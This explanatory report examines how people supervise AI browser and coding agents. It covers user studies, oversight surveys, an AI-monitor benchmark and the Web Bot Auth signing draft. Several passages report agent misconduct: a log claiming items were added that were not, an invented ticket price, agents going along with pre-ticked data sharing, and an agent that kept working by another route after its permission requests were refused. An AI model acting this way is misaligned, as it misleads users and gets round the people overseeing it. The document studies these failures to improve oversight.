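Like a control marker, a laptop's webcam light shows users that something is happening that they might not otherwise detect. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested whether people noticed the light when it came on. Only 45% of participants working on the computer noticed it, and 5% of those sitting in front of the computer but working on paper.

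In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added symbols on the screen, and 93% of the people working on the computer noticed, as did 59% of those working on paper. The improvement suggests that designers can do a lot to reduce inattention, and that a sign works better where people are already looking. The result supports marking the whole window, as Gemini does, over putting a badge on one tab.

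These numbers may not apply to agents. The participants had no particular reason to expect the camera to turn on, whereas a user who has just given an agent a task knows that it is running. That user is more likely to need to know, an hour later, whether it is still running or has stopped to ask a question. The participants who worked on paper are probably the better comparison for a user who leaves the agent to work alone. Regular users might also stop noticing a marker they see every day, which a short experiment can't measure.

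Noticing that a sign is missing seems to be harder still. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary online banking tasks and gradually removed the signs that the connection was secure. No participant withheld their password when the browser's indicators of an encrypted connection were removed. The researchers then removed a picture that the bank's site normally displayed at login to show that it was genuine, and 23 of the 25 participants using their own accounts still entered their passwords.

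A browser that signals the end of an agent's work only by switching off a glow also relies on users noticing that something is missing. So does a design that expects users to spot a fake request because the genuine notification is absent. A positive message, such as "You have control", would probably work better. The comparison with the bank customers is limited, since they were trying to complete a task themselves and had no agent to supervise. Some of them also played a role instead of using their own accounts, and this group behaved less securely. An experiment on agents that uses invented accounts could therefore make people look more careless than they would be with their own money.

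People can also notice a sign and misunderstand it. Chromium's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reported that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study understood the precise meaning of the padlock in Chrome's address bar. The padlock showed that the connection was encrypted, but many people took it to mean the website was trustworthy. Google decided to replace it with a more neutral icon.

*Information on "Remote Control"*, a post on Mozilla's support forum, describes a similar problem with the Firefox robot. A user had noticed the orange stripes, found the icon and read the hover text, which stated that the browser was under remote control, but still had no idea what was happening. They worried that it was a virus and asked whether they needed to keep covering their camera.

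This is one person's experience, but the developers knew that the icon could confuse people. Firefox 90 changed the hover text to name the component responsible (DevTools, Marionette or RemoteAgent), as Mozilla's *Hover text of remote control robot icon should explain the reason* describes. Developers would understand these names, but they would mean very little to the person covering their camera. An AI agent's marker could avoid this by naming the product the user chose and the task they gave it, such as "Claude is buying aquarium tickets in this tab."

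## Do people who supervise an agent catch its mistakes?

People who supervise an agent catch some of its mistakes and miss many, even when they can see everything it does. The most detailed evidence comes from three studies at Microsoft Research, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published in February 2026. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience with agents, so the general public would probably do worse. All three studies used Magentic-UI and its action trace, a record of the agent's steps, stated reasons and screenshots.

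### Mistakes in live sessions

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once so the researchers could see how people supervise while also doing other things. One task was to add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart. Another was to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site and save the names and links in an alphabetical file. The third was to work out how much a family of four that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again.

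Participants working with an agent got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, even though the researchers marked generously and accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the recipe list and 10 of 12 at the aquarium question. These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

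In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this: Magentic-UI had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

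Mistakes like these are easy to miss because nothing on the screen looks wrong. If the agent invents a child's ticket price, the total is still believable and adds up correctly. Most of the errors in the recipe task happened because the agent didn't scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible, so a viewer had to notice something the agent hadn't done.

Participants also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and decided that was good enough. The three participants who noticed that the aquarium's prices vary by day wanted to handle this in different ways, such as using the average or only weekend prices. A more capable agent would presumably find the youth price, but it still couldn't know which days a family prefers unless someone told it. Some supervision will remain useful even as agents improve.

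The researchers didn't run the same tasks without supervision, so the study can't show how many mistakes the participants prevented.

### When the action trace is wrong

The one failed pizza order shows the danger of relying on the agent's own account. The participant had asked for garlic puffs and fries as well as a pizza. The agent's log listed all three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

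An action trace mixes evidence from the website, such as a screenshot of the cart, with the model's descriptions of its own work, such as "added three items". If the model treats a failed click as successful, its description will contain the same error. A parent buying aquarium tickets should therefore check the cart on the aquarium's site before trusting the agent's summary.

Experienced users also rely on an agent's descriptions of its own work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents at work. When reviewing finished work, several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Another estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said its confidence made the errors hard to spot.

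Participants in the first Microsoft study found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways to summarise it: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants reviewed finished tasks and decided whether each answer was correct.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the other two. The ranking is tentative because each summary was tested on a different set of tasks, and some sets may have been harder. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

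Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence without showing whether the agent carried out each step properly. An agent might open the aquarium's site, choose a date, select four tickets and go to the checkout. The flowchart would look the same if the agent had chosen the wrong Saturday.

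Some participants also accepted an answer because it came with supporting screenshots, though they hadn't looked at all of them. The list of assumptions was more helpful, and two participants used it to find errors. One also liked that the checklist showed what the agent had failed to find, since the other summaries made the answer seem more certain than it was.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

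In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking its icons took the user to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with an ordinary trace. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely to check.

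| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is a measure of effect size. It expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

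g = correction × (average with new display − average with ordinary trace) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from their average. The average times taken to identify a wrong answer differ by 41 seconds, and the standard deviation is about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 0.67, which a small correction for sample size reduces to 0.65. The sign is negative because the new display took less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

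The confidence intervals are wide because the study was small. The interval for speed includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements, with 37 of 48 correct using the new display and 35 using the ordinary trace. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each group imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. The new display therefore seems to have made people more confident without helping them find more errors.

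The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement such as "Saturday at ten o'clock" would get a tick even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. One participant distrusted the ticks because they made the agent look completely certain. The study didn't test whether extra confidence leads to worse decisions, but someone who feels sure about a basket has less reason to check it again before paying.

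### Websites designed to mislead

The Microsoft tasks used ordinary websites, but an agent may also meet sites that try to manipulate it with tricks that designers call dark patterns. Common examples are a pre-ticked box that shares the customer's data and a false warning that an offer is about to end. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built test sites that resembled popular shops, social networks and video services. They tested 16 dark patterns, each on its own site.

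The researchers first ran six agents without supervision. Four used general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to operate a browser through Browser Use. The other two were Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator. Agents sometimes noticed a trick and went along with it anyway. Claude and DeepSeek recorded that a box for sharing information was already ticked, and left it ticked. Claude also noticed that a shop had added a duplicate item to the cart, then carried on to the checkout. A person who read those traces in time could have stepped in.

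Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the dark patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five. The researchers therefore chose it for the second part of the study, which had 22 participants. Each participant did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight.

The supervision was a simplified version of Operator's watch mode. Participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with its written plan beside it. They could pause the video, let it play on to approve an action, or skip the task to reject it. The researchers compared people supervising an agent with people working alone, not with an unsupervised agent, so the results show whether delegating with supervision is safer than doing the task yourself.

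The researchers report that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their percentages show an improvement in only ten. In another four, everyone avoided the trick with or without the agent, and in the remaining two, supervisors did worse. The table gives some of the larger differences and the two tasks where supervisors did worse.

| Dark pattern | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when supervising |
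|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked to share information | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Misleading claims about what other people chose | 100% | 91% |

Each percentage represents only about 11 people, so the two declines could easily be chance. The improvement for the ticked box is much larger.

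Much of this protection came from people ending the task. They often stopped when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided tricks they hadn't identified. Stopping is sensible on a suspicious site, but it means that some of the successes were abandoned purchases. The parent who stops the agent because it skipped the aquarium's terms avoids an unwanted donation but doesn't get the tickets.

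The five dark patterns that Operator had stopped to ask about were the five that supervisors avoided least often. When an agent asks for help, it passes the decision to someone who may fall for the trick. For example, many participants thought it was normal for a site to require an account, so they saw no reason to object to the registration.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected. One said they hadn't seen the others, and another later decided they would have chosen a different one. Eight described switching between the plan and the video, which often made them miss actions because the page changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice.

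These participants had nothing to do but watch a short recording. People probably pay less attention in real sessions, which include long waits. The agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced Operator, so the agents' success rates are a poor guide to current products. But the difficulty of watching two panels at once doesn't depend on the model.

### When nobody is watching

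Outside experiments, people often don't watch the agent. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues in July and August 2025 rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never set out to read an agent's reasoning while it worked. The few who looked did so quickly, relying on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that was taking unusually long. Even when they spotted a problem, correcting the agent partway through was unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

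These were experienced users, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The users focused on the time before and after a run. They gave the agent rules, discussed a plan with it and divided the work into small tasks, then reviewed the code when the agent had finished. The researchers suggest that small tasks made constant watching less necessary.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards suits code better than shopping. A developer can usually read and test the agent's changes before anyone else depends on them, and can restore the old version if they are wrong. A parent who reviews a browser session in the evening may discover that the agent has already bought tickets for the wrong day, and a sent email is even harder to take back. For a browser agent, a later review is mainly useful when the agent has only gathered information or filled a basket without paying.

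Leaving agents to work alone was still common a year later. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions and oversight, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 69.2% also said they interrupted or redirected agents while the agents were working, so the 40.2% doesn't mean that four in ten never supervise. Many probably watch some tasks closely and ignore others, since 70.1% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits with coding agents, so the figures may not apply to people who use an agent to shop.

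Permission requests bring some people back to the screen, but they don't always read the requests carefully. Just under half of respondents said they read requests carefully, while a fifth approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, they wouldn't read anything and would just test the result.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues also describe, suggests that people approve harmful requests too. In it, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and when an agent did more than it should have, a person had usually approved the action.

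Refusing a request may not prevent what the user objected to either. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. A browser agent could create the same doubt if a user refused to let it open a shop's account page and it then found the order details in their email. People who refuse a request should therefore say what they object to, because the agent may otherwise treat a broad objection as a ban on one step.

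Supervision becomes even harder when several agents run at once. One interviewee said it was impossible to tell what an agent's sub-agents, the helpers it assigns parts of a job to, were doing. In the first Microsoft study, eight of the 12 participants wanted to do something else while Magentic-UI ran, but another participant said it was hard to return to a task after missing an important point.

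Parallel sessions can also produce mistakes that don't appear in any single trace. Suppose the parent has one agent buying aquarium tickets and another booking the train. The first finds that Saturday is sold out and switches to Sunday, with the parent's approval. The second books the train for Saturday, as instructed. Each trace shows an agent following its instructions, so the parent will only find the conflict by comparing the two.

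### Can another AI system do the watching?

One response is to have an AI monitor read the trace and tell the user which decisions to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AgentMonBench, which tests how well AI models can do this for software projects. It has three parts with 100 cases each.

For the first part, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitor had to find where the code depended on a choice the documentation no longer specified. For the second, they changed five behaviours in each program in ways the existing tests didn't detect. In one example, they replaced a scoring rule that required an exact match with one that accepted similar answers.

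The third part is the most relevant to supervision because it uses real sessions between people and coding agents. In each session, the user had objected to something the agent did. The researchers removed everything from that objection onwards and asked the monitor to identify the decision that needed checking and the evidence for it. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

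The researchers tested eight models as monitors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. On the real sessions, the best score for describing the right decision was 0.518 out of 1. Two other AI models graded the descriptions, so this score is not the share of decisions that the monitor found. The best monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61 of the 100 sessions.

Both results came from monitors that used the researchers' own method for organising the trace. It groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, and keeps links to the original record. With the raw trace, the best result for evidence was 55 sessions out of 100.

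Three of the models were also compared by session length, and they did worse on longer sessions. With the raw trace, they found correct evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. The new method raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points. Users would need monitors most in these sessions, because people are least likely to read a very long trace themselves.

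AgentMonBench includes no browser tasks. Its real sessions contain only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, so the test can't show whether a monitor would find mistakes that people overlook. Magentic-UI's invented youth price would be a good test case, because half of the participants who got it never noticed.

An imperfect monitor could still help because it can check every line of several traces, which a person would get bored doing. But users might take the lack of a warning as proof that nothing went wrong, much as a row of green ticks may have reassured the participants at Microsoft. If the monitor raised false alarms, users would also start to dismiss its warnings, as they do permission requests.

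### Why people are poor monitors

Psychologists studied the supervision of machines long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers of automated factories and aircraft automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but then ask people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. The supervisor gets the hardest part of the job and loses the regular practice that would prepare them for it.

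The supervisor also knows less about the task than someone who does it themselves. A parent who books tickets sees the calendar, the prices and the box for claiming a discount. If an agent books them, the parent has to reconstruct all this from the trace. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had the same problem with code. One spent a long time trying to make a very small change, such as the size of a font, because the agent had written the code and the developer didn't understand it well.

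Boredom makes this worse. Vigilance, the ability to keep looking for something that rarely happens, declines quickly. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Watching an agent is similar, since dozens of correct clicks may come before a wrong one. As agents improve, wrong clicks become rarer and the task becomes more tedious.

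Automation complacency is a different problem, in which people check a system too little because it has usually worked. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied this in 1993 with a flight simulator. Participants had to fly the aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. They did well when watching the engines was their only job.

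In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% of respondents said they supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. This can be reasonable. Checking every restaurant search isn't worth the time if the agent nearly always gets them right and a mistake does little harm. But people may carry this trust over to a task where mistakes are expensive, such as buying tickets, even though a hundred good restaurant searches are weak evidence that the agent will choose the right ones.

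The comparison with pilots and factory operators has limits. Someone using a browser agent can usually pause it, which a pilot can't do with an aircraft. A product can also ask for approval just before a payment, so the user doesn't have to watch every earlier step. This reduces the problem of staying vigilant, though frequent requests can still make people complacent.

### Is imperfect supervision still worthwhile?

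Supervision can be useful without catching every mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research on three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better with human help than without it. Part of that benefit comes from people helping an agent that is stuck, so it doesn't measure how well they catch errors. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, though, people who supervised Operator were more than twice as likely to avoid the ticked box as those who worked alone.

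The third Microsoft study gives a rough idea of how much supervision could help. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, and a user who stopped just over half of an agent's mistakes would avoid a lot of trouble. Everyday users would probably catch a smaller share. The participants knew their job was to judge the answers, half of which were wrong, and had several minutes for each one. People at home will see fewer mistakes and have less reason to look for them.

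Supervision could also do harm if it encourages people to delegate too much. If an agent makes a serious mistake in two of every 100 purchases and the user catches half of these mistakes, one gets through. If the user then feels safe enough to delegate 200 purchases instead of 100, two get through, as many as if they had delegated 100 and checked none. None of these studies tested whether people behave this way, but the misplaced confidence found in the third Microsoft study makes it plausible.

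Companies may also rely too heavily on supervision. If a provider expects users to catch mistakes, it may feel less pressure to prevent them, and users then face the consequences of any they miss. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". Tang and colleagues want clear rules in advance about whether developers or the companies that deploy agents are liable, so that responsibility doesn't fall on users by default.

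On balance, the evidence supports keeping people involved but asking less of them. Continuous watching takes a lot of effort and still misses mistakes, so it is a weak main safeguard. A check just before an action that is hard to undo is more promising, particularly if the user can see the relevant facts on the website itself. Earlier checks can also help, because one wrong choice may spoil the rest of the task. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm steps along the way instead of only at the end.

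For the aquarium tickets, the parent could ignore most of the trace and read the date, time, number of tickets and total on the aquarium's payment page. That takes a few seconds and would be enough to notice the wrong Saturday, but the parent would notice a missing membership discount only if they already knew roughly what the tickets should cost.

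## How can an agent identify itself to a website?

An agent can identify itself by the name it sends, the network address it uses, a flag in its browser or a cryptographic signature. Names are the easiest to fake and signatures the hardest. But a valid signature shows only which service signed a request. Signing also works much better for a browser in the provider's cloud than for one on the user's laptop.

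### Names and network addresses

When a browser opens a page or submits a form, it sends the website a request that begins with several lines of text called headers. One header holds the user-agent string, which is written by the software sending the request and can say anything. If the aquarium gave special treatment to requests with "Google-Agent" in this string, a ticket tout's bot could use the same name.

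Honest agents may also have a reason to use a generic name. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft standard for signing requests, Meunier and Major (2026) point out that an agent running on Chromium may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even though it is also meant to be recognisable to sites.

A network address is harder to fake. The provider publishes a list of the addresses its agents use, and the site checks the address on each request against it. An impostor could put a false address on outgoing data, but the site's replies would go to that address, so the impostor couldn't load a page or log in. A match is therefore good evidence that the request came from a machine at a listed address.

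An IP address is better evidence of which machine sent a request than of who was using that machine. Many companies rent servers from cloud platforms, which own the addresses and may publish them in their own lists. Meunier and Major warn that there may be little to connect an address with the company renting it. An agent provider could buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. Address lists also don't help with a local agent, whose requests come from the user's home.

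A provider could instead agree on a secret code with each site. This could work for a few partners, but not for an agent that might visit any shop on the web. If many sites shared one code and one of them leaked it, the provider would have to replace it everywhere.

### The navigator.webdriver flag

A script on a web page can check the navigator.webdriver property to find out whether software is controlling the browser. Under *WebDriver* (2018), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for automated browser tests, the browser sets this property to true while it is under remote control. MDN's *Navigator*, a reference page for web developers, describes the property as "a standard way for co-operating user agents to inform the document". For example, a site could use the property to skip an animation that slows down its tests.

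When Chrome adopted the flag, Shekyan (2017) explained in *Intent to Implement & Ship* that developers had been using non-obvious clues to detect automated browsers. The flag gave cooperative browsers a simpler way to disclose automation.

The `navigator.webdriver` flag does little to expose an uncooperative agent. Mozilla's *Add navigator.webdriver attribute* says the flag isn't a foolproof way to detect automation. In *Set NavigatorAutomationInformation.webdriver to true when remote agent is listening*, ato, a Mozilla developer, explains that software can override the value, so the flag isn't really a security feature.

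In an early draft of the standard, W3C (2017) suggested that the flag could help sites resist denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a site with requests. The 2018 standard drops this suggestion and compares the flag to the "Evil Bit", a 2003 April Fools' joke proposing that attackers mark their own traffic as malicious.

If the flag is true, the browser is probably automated, since a human visitor has little reason to pretend to be a bot, but a false value is almost no evidence either way. According to MDN, Chrome sets the flag to true when it is started with certain switches, such as those for running automated tests or hiding the browser window. An agent that works through an extension in an ordinary Chrome window doesn't need those switches, so the aquarium's site would presumably get the same value as it would from a human visitor.

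### From a personal proposal to a working-group draft

A signature is the only one of these signals that requires a secret an impostor doesn't have. It relies on two long, mathematically linked numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone with the public key, including a website, can use it to check those signatures but not to produce new ones.

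Web Bot Auth applies this idea to automated visitors. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general standard for signing the messages that browsers and websites exchange. The signer chooses which parts of a message to sign. *Signing HTTP Messages* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2020), an early draft of the standard, describes a scheme designed to work even when the signer doesn't know the full message. This is useful because a request often passes through other companies' systems on its way to a site.

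Web Bot Auth began as an individual draft, Meunier's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2025). Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, announced it in May 2025 to mailing lists of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it had no official backing yet.

The Web Bot Auth working group approved *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) as a group document on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's document history, so descriptions of Web Bot Auth as an unadopted personal proposal are out of date. Sandor Major of Google is now the document's second author.

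The protocol is still a draft, which expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The IETF group developing it is behind schedule. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth*, set April 2026 as the date for sending a finished specification to the committee that approves standards. Providers and sites that use the protocol now may have to update their software as it changes.

### Buying the tickets with signed requests

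Suppose the parent asks a cloud agent to buy the aquarium tickets. The agent's provider has already created a key pair. It keeps the private key on its servers and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its website. Each entry can include the dates when the key becomes valid and expires. The key in the draft's sample directory lasts 30 days.

When the agent opens the ticket page, its software writes a short text listing the parts of the request it wants to sign. It signs this text with the private key and adds three headers to the request. The draft gives an example in which an agent at signer.example.com visits a site called origin.example.com, which can stand for the aquarium:

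| Header | Part | Value in the draft's example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | Address | signer.example.com | Where to find the agent's public keys |
| Signature-Input | Signed parts | "@authority" and "signature-agent" | The signature covers the name of the site and the Signature-Agent header |
| Signature-Input | created | 1700000000 | Time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
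| Signature-Input | expires | 1700011111 | Time when the signature stops being valid |
| Signature-Input | keyid | ba3e64== | A short code that identifies the public key |
| Signature-Input | tag | web-bot-auth | The protocol in use |
| Signature | Signature | abc== | The signature itself, shortened for the example |

This signature is valid for 11,111 seconds, or a little over three hours. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours.

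The aquarium can check the signature itself or leave that to Cloudflare or Akamai. The checker reads the Signature-Agent header and, if it doesn't already have the agent's keys, downloads the directory from signer.example.com. It picks the key identified by the keyid, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that text.

If someone has changed a signed part, the text will be different and the test will fail. It will also fail if an impostor names signer.example.com but signs with another key, because that key isn't in the directory. The checker must also reject an expired signature.

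The checker may verify the signature, find it invalid, or be unable to verify it either way, perhaps because the agent's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat the last case separately, since a failed download isn't evidence of bad intentions. If a popular provider's directory went down, many of its agents could become unverifiable at once, and a site that blocked them all would turn away real customers.

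Sites also have to record which directory each key came from. Suppose a ticket tout publishes a key on their own website and visits the aquarium's site, which stores the key. The tout then sends a request that names ChatGPT's address but uses the tout's key. If the aquarium's site looks up only the key, it will find a match and may attribute the request to ChatGPT without checking OpenAI's directory, so OpenAI couldn't prevent the error. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the address and key together.

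After a successful check, the aquarium can let the agent in, limit how often it visits or block it. It can recognise the same agent next month even if the provider has changed its keys, because the directory's address stays the same. If a visitor sends no signature, the aquarium can refuse the request and ask for one, though people using ordinary browsers can't provide one.

### Copied signatures and stolen keys

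The sample signature covers the name of the site but not the page or the action, so for about three hours anyone who obtained a copy could attach it to any other request to the aquarium. A tout who copied it from a visit to the opening hours page could request hundreds of tickets in the agent's name. The tout couldn't spend the parent's money without access to the parent's account, but the aquarium might blame the agent for the traffic.

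The encryption on ordinary web connections makes a signature hard to intercept, though someone might find it in a server's logs. An agent can also sign the page's path and the type of request, which makes a stolen signature much less useful. Meunier and Major recommend this for agents that want narrower signatures, but don't require it.

When a customer submits a ticket order, the browser usually sends details such as the date and number of tickets in the body of the request. A Web Bot Auth signature doesn't cover the body unless the agent adds and signs a digest, a short code calculated from the body's contents. Without a signed digest, an intermediary that handles the request could change the date from Saturday to Sunday and the signature would still be valid.

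Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated visitors only read pages, and requiring it would make every agent hold back data until the digest was calculated. This makes sense for search crawlers, but an agent that buys things should include the digest, since the request body contains the details that the customer and the shop might later dispute.

A stolen private key is more serious because the thief can produce new signatures. The provider can remove the key from its directory but cannot alert sites that have already stored it, so they will notice only when they next download the directory. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep their copy for a day, so a thief could keep impersonating the agent for up to a day after the provider removed the key.

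### What a valid signature leaves out

A valid signature shows that someone with a private key signed the request and that the matching public key appears at a particular web address, but not that the agent's owner is honest. A fraudster can register a domain such as ticket-helper.example, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If sites block that address, the fraudster can set up another. Meunier and Major accept this and say the protocol is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

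The working group's charter excludes several other things a site might want to know, including the end user's identity. The aquarium still has to get that from the account login. The signature also doesn't show whether the customer approved the purchase.

Identifying only the agent, and not the person using it, can cause trouble when many people use the same agent. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses Ezra to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three. If a client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove who authorised it.

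The charter also excludes a shared vocabulary for a bot's intentions. An agent may add a header describing its purpose and include it in the signature, but sites and agents have no agreed terms for "buying tickets" or "comparing prices". The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would let a provider publish a card describing its agent's identity, purpose and expected number of requests. It was an individual draft when Meunier and Major cited it in September. Because the card describes the agent as a whole, the aquarium couldn't use it to find out what the agent had come to do on a particular visit.

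The group's work doesn't cover reputation either. The protocol gives a site's operator a stable address under which to record an opinion of an agent, but no way to share that opinion with other sites. A small aquarium whose website gets few visits from agents may therefore have to rely on a traffic-filtering company's judgement.

Finally, the group won't develop ways to distinguish people from bots that choose not to sign. Meunier and Major insist that a site can't learn anything about a sender from an unsigned request, which may come from a person, an honest agent whose provider hasn't adopted the protocol or a bot trying to hide. Most web requests are unsigned, so if a site treated every unsigned visitor as suspicious, most of those visitors would be its human customers.

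A request can also carry more than one signature, for example when one company supplies the agent and another rents out the remote browser it uses. In the draft's example, Alice's agent signs parts of a request, and the remote browser then adds its own signature, which covers the first. The site can verify that both contributed, but it can't tell whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it, because the draft leaves delegation to other documents.

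### Where would a local agent keep its key?

In a cloud browser, the provider controls both the private key and the computer that sends the requests. An agent in a person's own browser sends requests from a machine the provider doesn't control, which makes the key hard to keep secret.

If the provider put its private key inside the extension or browser it distributes, every user would have a copy, and anyone who extracted it could sign requests in the provider's name. A site would have no reason to trust those signatures once the key leaked.

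A separate key for each copy of the software would limit the damage from a leak. But it would also let sites track a person's browser wherever the agent went, which is why Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to a particular person. A popular agent's directory might also have to list millions of keys, but the draft tells sites to limit how many they will accept.

The most practical arrangement may be for the provider to keep the key on its servers and sign requests for the local browser. Each time the agent opened a page, the browser would send the relevant details to the provider and get back a signature. This would add a delay and reveal to the provider which sites the agent visits, though a cloud model that chooses the agent's actions usually receives that information anyway.

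The provider would still need to know that each request for a signature came from its own agent. Otherwise, a ticket tout could open an ordinary account, write a program that imitates the extension and collect genuine signatures for a bot. Limits on each account would reduce this abuse but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

To avoid the delay, the provider could issue one signature for the whole aquarium site and let the browser reuse it for several hours. The protocol allows this, but Meunier and Major list it among the practices to avoid. The signature would work like a temporary password that the user could copy into another program.

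The draft doesn't specify which of these arrangements to use. It assumes that the agent has access to a signing key when it sends a request, but doesn't explain how to protect that key on a user's laptop. In its example of an agent with a separate browser, the browser is remote. The charter covers AI agents that act for end users and doesn't exclude those running on the user's own machine. It also commits the group to producing guidance on managing keys, so the group could still address how to protect keys on laptops.

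For now, whether an agent identifies itself can depend on where it runs. In *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*, an article for Akamai, Brent Maynard reports that OpenAI's Dots agent signs its requests when it runs in the cloud but not when it works on the customer's computer. He says OpenAI tells customers to switch to their own computer if a site blocks the cloud browser. A site that blocks signed agents may therefore get visits from the same agent without a signature.

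### Separating the person's clicks from the agent's

Even if the key were stored safely, a site would have trouble telling whether the person or the agent took a given action. Maynard notes that human and automated activity are harder to tell apart when both happen in one logged-in session.

Web Bot Auth signs requests rather than clicks. In principle, the browser could sign only the requests that result from the agent's actions. If the agent opened the ticket page and the parent then opened the page about pushchairs, the aquarium would receive one signed and one unsigned request from the same account.

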